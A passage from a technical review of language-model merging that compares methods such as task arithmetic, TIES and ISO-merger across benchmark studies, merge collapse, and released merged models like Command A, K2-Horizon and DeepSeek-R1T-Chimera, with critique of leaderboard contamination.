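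The results in the table are averages over all eight base models. The last column shows how many combinations of settings had to be tried on validation data for each method.

| Method | Normalised score, five domains | General knowledge kept | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher merging | 83.0% | 85.7% | 0 |
| DARE | 83.1% | 87.1% | 30 |
| Model soup (plain average) | 83.1% | 91.0% | 0 |
| TIES | 84.8% | 91.7% | 30 |
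| RegMean | 86.9% | 87.8% | 5 |
| Task arithmetic | 87.2% | 88.3% | 10 |
| Consensus task arithmetic | 87.6% | 89.8% | 35 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, largest changes | 89.1% | 89.8% | 5 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, trained mask | 89.7% | 87.8% | 0 |

The base model mattered more than the method. Scores ranged from 57.0% to 80.7% on the plain 3-billion-weight Llama, and from 91.6% to 98.6% on its instruction-tuned version. He and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gives the experts a longer shared history, which keeps their weights closer together. Part of the difference may come from the score itself, since an instruction-tuned base model probably already has more of the experts' abilities. They conclude that merges of the larger plain models consistently recover over 90% of the experts' performance, but only six of the 18 results in their table exceed that level.

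Some merges scored above 100%, including consensus task arithmetic, which reached 106.5% on the instruction-tuned Gemma with 9 billion weights. The published scores are averages over the five domains, so they do not show which experts the merged model outperformed or whether performance collapsed in any domain. Safety is the obvious concern, because the model that Wang, Gu and colleagues merged from experts in the same five domains refused fewer harmful requests than the average expert did.

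#### What merging costs

Merging is fast, but each setting tried requires building a merged model and testing it on validation data from every domain. In timings on the 3-billion-weight Llama, TIES and DARE took longest because they had 30 combinations of settings to test. Fisher merging and the trained-mask version of Localize-and-Stitch avoid that search but need about as much memory as full fine-tuning. He et al. advise starting with a plain average, then trying task arithmetic or the simpler version of Localize-and-Stitch if validation data are available.

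Training five experts takes about as much computation as training one joint model. The jointly trained models generally did better in the five domains, particularly when the tasks did not conflict and the data mixture was balanced.

### Forgetting outside the trained domains

Joint training did worse than merging on general knowledge, which He et al. tested with exam questions on many subjects, reading comprehension, questions about medical research and French-to-English translation. Their explanation is that merging keeps the weights closer to the base model through small coefficients and trimming. Consistent with this, the table shows that the plain average, which gives each of the five experts a coefficient of 0.2, kept more general knowledge than task arithmetic, which usually needed larger coefficients to do well in the trained domains.

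Merges of the plain 8- and 9-billion-parameter models kept only 60% to 82% of the base model's general performance, while merges of the plain 2- and 3-billion-parameter models kept 85% or more. The larger models were trained at five times the learning rate, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

A ratio of average scores can also miss forgetting, because a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right before and after training may have forgotten 15 answers and gained 15 others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) instead compares answers question by question, before and after post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training). It counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before and wrongly afterwards.

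Some of those 15 may have been lucky guesses. On questions with k options, the share of answers that flip from right to wrong by chance is roughly

(1 − a) / (k − 1) · (1 − a′)

where a and a′ are the accuracies before and after. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this gives 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, so about 12 of the 15 count as real forgetting.

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and merging did not reliably reduce it. This is consistent with MergeBench, where merging did well on average scores and in comparison with joint training, because a merged model can forget less than a jointly trained one and still lose many individual answers that the base model had right.

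### Merging experts found online

MergeBench's experts have clearly separate jobs and the same training recipe, whereas *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) merges models that other people have published. It uses 12 fine-tuned versions of each of four base models (Llama with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion). For each base model, the study merged 15 random sets of two, four, six, eight and ten experts, and then all 12. It tested the merges on 16 multiple-choice benchmarks covering common sense, science, medicine and reasoning.

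Two of the six methods are new here. Model Stock moves from the base model towards the average of the experts, and moves a shorter distance when the experts differ more. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker singular directions of a merge made by another method. The table shows averages over the four base models. The middle columns give the share of merges that beat the base model, and the last column gives the mean change in accuracy, in percentage points, from merging ten experts.

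| Method | 2 experts | 6 experts | 10 experts | Change with 10 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49% | 100% | 100% | +0.93 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23% | 63% | 98% | +0.89 |
| TIES | 78% | 87% | 80% | +0.17 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | 72% | 97% | 100% | +0.35 |
| Model Stock | 53% | 82% | 80% | +0.11 |
| TSV-Merge | 22% | 8% | 7% | −2.14 |
| Iso-C | 33% | 12% | 0% | −3.73 |

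A quarter of the single experts beat their base model, and on average the experts scored 1.11 points below it. Task arithmetic alone merged them into a model that reliably beat the base model, by about one point. Hitit and colleagues ran it as a plain average, giving each of ten experts a coefficient of 0.1. The experts' task vectors were mostly close to perpendicular, and averaging them left a small change that kept the merged model near the base model.

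Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single expert for three of the four base models, but their results don't support this. Depending on the base model, between two and nine of the 12 single experts scored higher than the one they call the best, so the baseline they used must be too low.

#### Why these experts merge differently

The people who trained the expert models on Hugging Face never planned to merge them. The collections in this study included models for finance, theorem proving and particular languages, models altered to refuse fewer requests, and one that screens requests for safety. Their purposes sometimes overlap and sometimes conflict, and their training lengths and learning rates vary. Methods such as TSV-Merge assume that the strongest directions of each task vector hold a distinct skill. If those directions mostly reflect an unusual training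 recipe, preserving them at full strength moves the merged model far from the base model for little benefit.

Hitit and colleagues used three maths experts and three medical experts for each of two Qwen3 models. Merging all six gave nearly the same results on medical questions as merging only the three medical experts, and likewise for maths. Adding experts from the other domain did little harm when the domains were clear.

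The tests measure general ability, so they don't show whether the merged models kept each expert's specialized skills. A merged model could gain a point on common-sense questions and still have lost all of the theorem-proving expert's skill.

### Merges that destroy the model

Most of the losses described so far are partial, but some merged models can barely write. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign in the weights that would predict this failure before merging. They evaluated 22 merges of two to eight experts from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families on six benchmarks. In seven merges, the mean score fell more than ten points below the base model's or the perplexity rose above 100. The other 15 stayed within a point of the base model or beat it.

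Their score starts from how much the experts' changes to a weight vary. For K experts it is the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change:

I = (τ₁² + … + τₖ²)/K − ((τ₁ + … + τₖ)/K)²

If two experts change a weight by 0.8 and −0.6, I is 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. If both change it by 0.8, I is zero. The interference score for the whole merge is

c · √(Ī / K)

where Ī is the mean of I over the merged weights and c is an extra number that multiplies the average task vector. Lee and colleagues set c to 1/K, so with two experts each task vector had a coefficient of only a quarter. They also shrank the longer task vectors to the length of the shortest and merged only the feed-forward blocks.

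They measured nine merges and set an interference threshold of 0.0019, which falls between the scores of the harmless merges and those of the destructive ones. They then predicted the outcomes of another 14 merges before testing them and got 12 right. The table shows six of the 22 merges. Its interference scores are multiplied by 1,000, so the threshold is 1.9, and the other columns are mean benchmark scores.

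| Merged experts | Interference score | Base model | Plain merge | Repaired merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese and biomedical text, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| Maths and code, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| Maths and finance, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Code and code chat, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Maths and chat, DeepSeek 7B | 0.23 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 46.6 |
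| Reasoning and general chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 59.3 | 62.6 | 59.6 |

All five merges above the threshold collapsed, but so did two below it. The score missed the two code models probably because they share most of their history. Both had moved a long way from the base model in the same direction, so their changes were large but hardly varied. A simpler measure, the overall size of the changes, separated the merges that collapsed from those that didn't in all 22 cases, while measures of how often the experts' signs conflict did worse than chance. This suggests that collapse is more closely tied to how far the experts have moved from the base model than to how much they disagree.

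Longer training can make a pair of experts merge poorly. Lee and colleagues continued the pre-training of two small Qwen models, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merged model scored 55.4, close to the base model's 56.1. Another billion tokens at five times the learning rate improved both experts in their own domains but lowered the merged model's score to 35.8.

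#### The repair

The repair, called PRISM, averages the task vectors first and then moves every entry of the average towards zero by an amount λ, stopping at zero:

new change = sign(δ) · max(0, |δ| − λ), where λ = σ√(2 ln n)

Here δ is the averaged change, σ is the square root of the layer's mean interference and n is the number of weights in the layer. For these models λ is about six times σ, which would remove nearly everything, so a further rule keeps at least the largest 0.1% of entries. PRISM does nothing when few of the experts' changes have opposite signs, so it left the two missed merges broken.

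The repair mostly undid the merge of the maths and code experts, leaving a change only 2.2% as long as the plain average. On MATH-500, the repaired merge scored 30.2, compared with 53.6 for the maths expert and 38.2 for the base model. On HumanEval, it scored 51.2, compared with 59.8 for the code expert and 56.7 for the base model, though with a different prompt format it beat the base model by 65.9 to 62.8. Scaling the plain average down to the same length also prevented the collapse, with a mean of 68.1 on the six benchmarks. Lee and colleagues recommend the repair only above the threshold, because plain averaging brought gains below it, as with the two Llama experts.

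Comparisons between methods can depend heavily on merge strength. With the same maths and code experts, Iso-C scored 29.3 when the strength c was 0.5 and 66.6 when it was 0.1. Hitit and colleagues ran Iso-C and TSV-Merge at full strength, which moved the merged models much further from the base model than the other merges did. The low scores of these two methods may therefore be partly due to the strength setting.

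### Merging against joint training on one small model

Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, compared merging with its main alternatives on Laya, a model of 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions in one pass without generating text. They fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 synthetic examples, then trained four specialists from the same released weights, adding one kind of example to each: options with altered names, a set of labels for personnel requests, texts containing misleading instructions, or long texts full of filler. The table shows what share of the specialists' gains over the plain fine-tuned model each system kept, with 95% intervals in brackets, and the change in general accuracy in percentage points.

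| System | Share of gains kept | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four specialists | 52% (38–64) | +1.7 |
| Sum of the four changes at full strength | 42% (3–63) | −9.0 |
| TIES | 64% (50–76) | +1.5 |
| Ensembles, six versions | 26–54% | – |
| Joint training, two models | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 |

Joint training kept more than 100% because the joint models beat the specialists at their own skills. The full sum did badly partly because the specialists' changes were similar, with an average cosine of 0.45, so adding all four counted the shared part several times. DARE, which leaves the expected sum unchanged, did not help. The ensembles did no better than averaging the weights, unlike in Lotfi and colleagues' Phi-2 experiments. In an ensemble, three of the four specialists lack the skill a question needs and can outweigh the one that has it. Only choosing the most confident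 member's answer matched the averaged weights, and it needed four or five passes per question.

Khan and colleagues also turned published explanations of merging into ten numerical predictions before running the new experiments. One held, one held in part, seven failed and one could not be tested. Because the specialists are unusually similar and language models wrote and labelled all the examples, these results do not refute the theories, but they are a reason not to apply them everywhere.

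### Uneven losses across tasks

Real results resemble the invented table at the start of this discussion. *HR-Merge* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merged six LoRA experts built on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The tasks all ask whether one text follows from or answers another. The TIES merge had an average normalised score of 90.5%, but it scored only 69.6% on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and slightly beat the expert on another task. A version of TIES that first maps the LoRA changes into a shared space averaged 93.3%, and QNLI was again the weakest task at 83.6%.

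Huang and colleagues then tried to restore the missing ability. For each expert, they took the residual (the expert's task vector minus the merged change) and added its largest 10% to the merged model. On eight image tasks, this raised the average normalised score from 93.3% to 99.1% when each patched model was tested only on the task it was patched for. But every patch lowered the score on every other task, by 11.7 points on average. The patch for handwritten digits lowered the traffic-sign score by 27.9 points. A small number of the merged weights were wrong for each task, and those weights mattered to the other tasks too.

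Their method therefore merges the residuals instead of adding them. It gives more weight to tasks with more headroom, the fraction of the expert's validation accuracy that the first merge lost:

headroom = max(0, 1 − merged accuracy / expert accuracy)

The method adds the combined correction to the merged model at a strength chosen on validation data, which can be zero. On the six language tasks, QNLI rose from 83.6% to 90.0% and the average from 93.3% to 94.3%, while two other tasks fell by about 0.6 points each. This is a reasonable tradeoff for someone who needs every task to work, though the average alone makes the improvement look small.

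### Weaknesses in the comparisons

Several studies tuned their merging settings on the same data they used for scoring. Hitit et al. chose the strengths for task arithmetic and TIES based on the average accuracy of the 12-expert merges on the same 16 benchmarks. This gave task arithmetic little advantage, because its accuracy barely changed between strengths of 0.1 and 1.9. However, they report no such search for TSV-Merge or Iso-C. Khan et al. found a TIES setting that kept 76% of the specialists' gains instead of 64%, and say they picked it using the test items. He et al. tuned on substitute tasks, which is fairer, but they used science questions from MMLU to tune for maths and MMLU again to measure forgetting.

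The benchmarks also use small samples. MergeBench has one expert per domain for each base model, so the effect of an unlucky training run can be mistaken for a property of the domain. Replacing one of Laya's specialists with a copy trained from a different random seed changed the share of gains kept by up to 8 points for the average and 23 points for the full sum. Differences of a few points between merging methods are smaller than these maximum changes. The 15 random merges of ten experts in Hitit's study are not independent, because any two sets of ten drawn from 12 experts share at least eight.

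The models in these comparisons are also small. The largest was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which Lee and colleagues used for a single merge. Yadav, Vu and colleagues tested models with up to 64 billion weights, but on simpler tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing.

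## Merging in released models

Developers have merged much larger models than the benchmark studies did, including models with 111, 375 and 671 billion weights. They report on models they chose to release, using benchmarks they picked, and rarely publish failed merges. None of the three developers below compares its merged model with one trained jointly on the same data, so their figures show how a merge compares with the models it was made from, but not whether training those models separately was better than joint training.

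### Command A

Cohere, in *Command A* (2025), describes a language model for businesses with 111 billion weights. The company merged experts twice after pre-training:

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model to follow instructions. This model is the base model for the first experts.
2. Train six experts from it, for code, maths, safety, many languages, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts.
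3. Merge the six.
4. Train six new experts from the merged model, using reinforcement learning or pairs of better and worse answers.
5. Merge again.
6. Train the result further on style and human preferences, which the company calls polishing.

Both merges were weighted averages, with coefficients that a team searched for by hand. Raising an expert's coefficient usually improved performance in its domain, but the team found the resulting losses in other domains much harder to predict. They raised the coefficients of experts in domains where the merged model was weak and tried small changes to the best merge so far. Spherical interpolation and task vectors brought no significant improvement. Each merge took little compute, but the team tracked about 500 metrics, so evaluation became the bottleneck.

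The team also made merges that left out one expert at a time, to find experts that damaged the others. When an expert caused damage, they added a little data from the other domains to its training. Small differences in style or formatting between the experts' shared data were enough to cause problems. The best maths expert did not always produce the best merged model, so the maths team first merged its candidates with instruction-following experts and then chose those that kept both abilities.

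Cohere reports that merging lowered scores by 1.8% on average compared with the experts, and that most measures stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's score. Merging preserved document-based answering and general ability best and code worst. It was also very stable at this size. Large changes to the coefficients moved a domain's performance by only 2% to 3%, and very few candidate merges failed badly at anything.

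The 1.8% loss is a share of the experts' scores, so the merged model could have lost a much larger share of their improvement over the base model. The average also includes the measures the team tracked while searching for a good merge, so it probably makes the merge look somewhat better than it is.

The released model also had more training, or polishing, after the second merge. Cohere found that a few training steps at a tenth to a twentieth of the usual learning rate brought many measures up to the experts' level or above it. Human judges compared the merged model's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after polishing. Counting a tie as half a win, the merged model's win rate rose from 30.0% to 46.8% on code and from 43.2% to 50.4% on general questions.

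Even so, the final model scored lower than the code expert on some tests. It scored 79.5 against the expert's 85.5 on Spider, which tests writing database queries, and 55.7 against 64.6 on translating the old programming language COBOL into Python. It scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, with 26.8 against the expert's 23.4. The final model differs from the expert through both merging and polishing, so these differences cannot be attributed to merging alone.

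### K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* (Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion weights, of which 23 billion process each token. The institute used reinforcement learning to train five experts from one checkpoint, one each for web search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance. It decided against training on all the domains together because fast progress in one can hold back another, and a failure in one can spread. Training the experts separately also lets different teams work on different computers. The institute acknowledges that a skill learned in one domain cannot help the others during training.

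In most layers, a router chooses eight of 192 feed-forward blocks for each token, and one shared block processes every token. The institute used one method to merge the attention weights and the shared blocks, and another to merge everything else.

#### ISO-merger

The first method, ISO-merger, comes from Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*. TSV-Merge and Iso-C decompose the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix. ISO-merger decomposes the whole matrix, W₀ = U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ, where U₀ and V₀ hold the output and input directions and Σ₀ their strengths. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning turns the directions and hardly touches the strengths. In one released reasoning model, the change in strengths was about 2% as large as the whole weight change, compared with 32% for the supervised fine-tuning that came before it. Putting the original strengths back preserved most of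 what the model had gained. (The 2% is also roughly what a random change would give, so reinforcement learning does not seem to avoid changing the strengths.)

For each weight matrix, the method works as follows:

1. Decompose the base model's matrix and each expert's. Flip the signs of an expert's directions where necessary, because reversing an input direction and its output direction together leaves the matrix unchanged.
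2. Subtract the base model's directions from each expert's, and keep only the part of the difference that amounts to a small rotation. By default, drop the changes to the weakest tenth of the directions.
3. Give each expert a coefficient that accounts for its overlap with the others.
4. Add the weighted changes to U₀ and V₀, then replace the results by the nearest matrices whose columns are perpendicular and of length one.
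5. Multiply the new directions by the old strengths: W = U Σ₀ Vᵀ.

In the third step, gᵢ is the approximate weight change that expert i's rotation causes. The coefficients c should satisfy, for every expert i,

⟨c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + cₖgₖ, gᵢ⟩ = ⟨gᵢ, gᵢ⟩

so that the merged change contains each expert's own change at full strength. For two experts with equally large changes and a cosine of ρ between them, both coefficients are 1/(1 + ρ). Perpendicular changes get coefficients of one, as in the full sum of task vectors. Nearly identical changes get about a half each, as in a plain average. Limits on the coefficients prevent extreme values.

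The fourth step works only when rotations are small. If two experts turn the same direction by 2 and 3 degrees towards two perpendicular directions, adding both changes gives a vector of length 1.002 instead of 1, so little correction is needed. The Institute of Foundation Models measured typical rotations of 1.6 to 3.8 degrees in its own experts. When it rebuilt those experts with the base model's strengths, the rebuilt versions missed a median of 1.4% of the weight changes.

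#### Why the routed blocks got a different rule

Every token passes through the attention weights and the shared block, so all five experts change them. ISO-merger's coefficients are meant for these overlapping changes. A routed block changes only when the router sends it tokens, so a given weight may have changed in only one expert. The institute used RAM, from *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), for the routed blocks, the router and the normalisation weights. At each weight, RAM averages the changes only from experts that changed it, here by more than 0.00001. If only one expert changed a weight, RAM keeps that change at its original size, whereas its variant RAM+ enlarges it.

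RAM helps less when the experts all change the same weights. McClendon's LoRA experts shared 65% of their changed weights, and RAM came close to plain averaging there. The institute also tried ISO-merger on the routed blocks and measured no gain.

#### Scores before and after the merge

The merge took a few minutes. The table shows scores for the model before reinforcement learning, the expert trained for each kind of task, and the merged model. It also includes the released model's scores where they use the same measure.

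| Test | Base model | Expert | Merged | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service with tools) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| GDPval (professional documents) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | – |
| Omniscience, correct answers | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
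| Omniscience, avoiding invented answers | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 | 74.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 37.8 | – | 46.1 | 70.2 |

The merged model kept 65% of the tool-use expert's gain on banking and about 89% of the reasoning expert's gain on Humanity's Last Exam. It beat the relevant expert on the other targeted tests, although by only 0.6 points on GDPval, and the institute gives no margins of error. One likely reason for the gains is that the experts learned some of the same skills. During training, the share of attempts with an invalid tool call fell from 32.2% to 0.1% for the knowledge-work expert and from 28.6% to 0.7% for the search expert. Merging tends to preserve skills that several experts share, but joint training would have shared them too.

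The released scores include the effect of another 330 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning after the merge. This training fixed faults that the merge had left or made worse. On Terminal-Bench, the model got stuck repeatedly sending interrupt commands in 12.9% of attempts before reinforcement learning, 11.6% after merging, and less than 1% after the fine-tuning. Replies that the test software rejected for their format rose from 1.49 per attempt to 3.26 after reinforcement learning and merging, then fell to 0.11 after the fine-tuning.

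### The Chimera models

TNG Technology Consulting, a German company, built its first released merge, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, from whole parts of two models. Both parents come from the Chinese company DeepSeek and descend from DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers, and V3-0324 answers more briefly. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chimera takes its routed blocks from R1 and its attention weights, shared blocks and router from V3-0324. The merge needed no coefficients because every weight comes unchanged from one parent.

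They arrived at this design by mixing the parents in many proportions. In one series they mixed all the weights, and in another only the routed blocks. They also tried an equal mix that kept V3-0324's weights wherever the two models differed by less than a threshold. Scores held up until the threshold was high enough to start excluding R1's routed blocks, which suggested that these blocks hold much of R1's reasoning ability.

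All of the mixtures worked. The score, an average over MT-Bench (open-ended conversation) and the 2024 AIME (a school mathematics competition), changed gradually with R1's share, but some behaviours changed abruptly. When the researchers started every answer with the marker that opens R1's reasoning, models with an R1 share of at least 0.504 usually closed the reasoning, while models with a smaller share generally did not. The length of the answers also rose steeply near an equal mix. A small change in the coefficients can therefore change a model's behaviour sharply with little effect on its average score.

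The Chimera scored about as well as R1 and used about 40% fewer output tokens. By late May 2025, one hosting service was processing almost five billion tokens a day with it. The evidence for its ability is limited because the only tests reported were AIME, which has 30 problems a year, and BigCodeBench, which tests programming. Its parents are also two versions of a general model, so the result provides little evidence about merging experts from separate domains. Other methods can also shorten reasoning. Klagges and colleagues cite work on another model, Kimi k1.5, in which fine-tuning with a penalty on long answers saved more tokens than merging did.

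### Merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hobbyists and small companies merged models too, and around the start of 2024 their merges took many of the top places on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models on public tests. Merging needs no training, so one person could produce many models. Maxime Labonne's automerger picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and combined them, using spherical interpolation 40% of the time and DARE with TIES otherwise, according to *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*.

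Some of these merges were probably better models, since averaging good models fine-tuned from one base model can cancel their errors. But choosing which models to merge and which merges are best by test score also favors models that scored well by chance. If 100 merges all had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors on a test of 1,300 questions, the best would score about 78% by chance. The real effect would be smaller because merges of the same few models make many of the same errors, but the leaderboard received thousands of models, which would make it larger. When Hitit and colleagues merged published models chosen at random, they gained only about one point over the base model.

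The other objection was contamination. A model trained on the test questions can score well by remembering the answers, and users suspected that several popular ingredients had been trained on GSM8K, the school maths test. Merges of these models were then used in further merges. Merging best preserves knowledge that all the models share, and models with a contaminated ancestor all remember the same answers, just as all of Zaman and colleagues' models had memorised the same news articles.

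The leaderboard's staff asked people to label merges and hid the labelled ones from the main view. In *Announcement*, staff member clefourrier said that some users then removed the label and that Hugging Face began to flag unlabelled merges automatically. Complaints continued in the discussion *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, where the staff agreed that merging differs from using computing power for training. Participants in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* suggested keeping the test questions private.

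In 2024 Hugging Face switched its leaderboard to harder tests, and *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places. The switch also removed old contamination, so the changes in rank do not show how much of the earlier ranking was undeserved. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

### Why developers report smaller losses

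Command A lost 1.8% of its experts' scores on average, whereas the methods in MergeBench lost 10% to 17%. Yadav, Vu and colleagues found that larger models absorb more experts, so size may explain the gap, but small models can also lose little. Zhu and colleagues merged published experts trained by reinforcement learning, three built on a 7-billion-weight model and two on a 1.5-billion-weight model. The table gives mean scores over all the tests, and its third row averages each expert's scores in its own domain.

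| Model | 7 billion weights: code, tools, memory | 1.5 billion weights: code, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.9 | 30.0 |
| Best single expert | 60.8 | 41.2 |
| Each expert on its own domain | 63.0 | 43.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| TSV-Merge | 62.0 | 43.2 |
| TIES | 62.4 | 43.5 |
| RAM | 62.9 | 43.5 |
| ISO-merger | 63.8 | 44.4 |

Even task arithmetic came within two points of the experts at both sizes. ISO-merger beat task arithmetic by about two points and beat TIES by about one, so the choice of method mattered less than it did for the image classifiers. Selective merging can therefore explain part of K2-Horizon's result, but a small loss doesn't require it. Command A's merges were weighted averages of all the weights.

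A better explanation is that the experts were closer to one another. In MergeBench, merges kept more of the experts' scores when the experts had started from an instruction-tuned model. Cohere started its experts from a model that already followed instructions and trained each on some of the others' data, much as Kim and colleagues did with their maths and code experts. The directions of K2-Horizon's experts had turned by only a few degrees. But closeness alone is not enough. McClendon's experts trained for only five iterations, and their merges still passed a smaller share of tests than the jointly trained model.

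Researchers usually compare methods for merging a fixed set of experts, but developers can also change the experts. Cohere retrained experts that clashed and adjusted the merging coefficients against hundreds of measures. It says much of the effort went into changing how the experts were trained.
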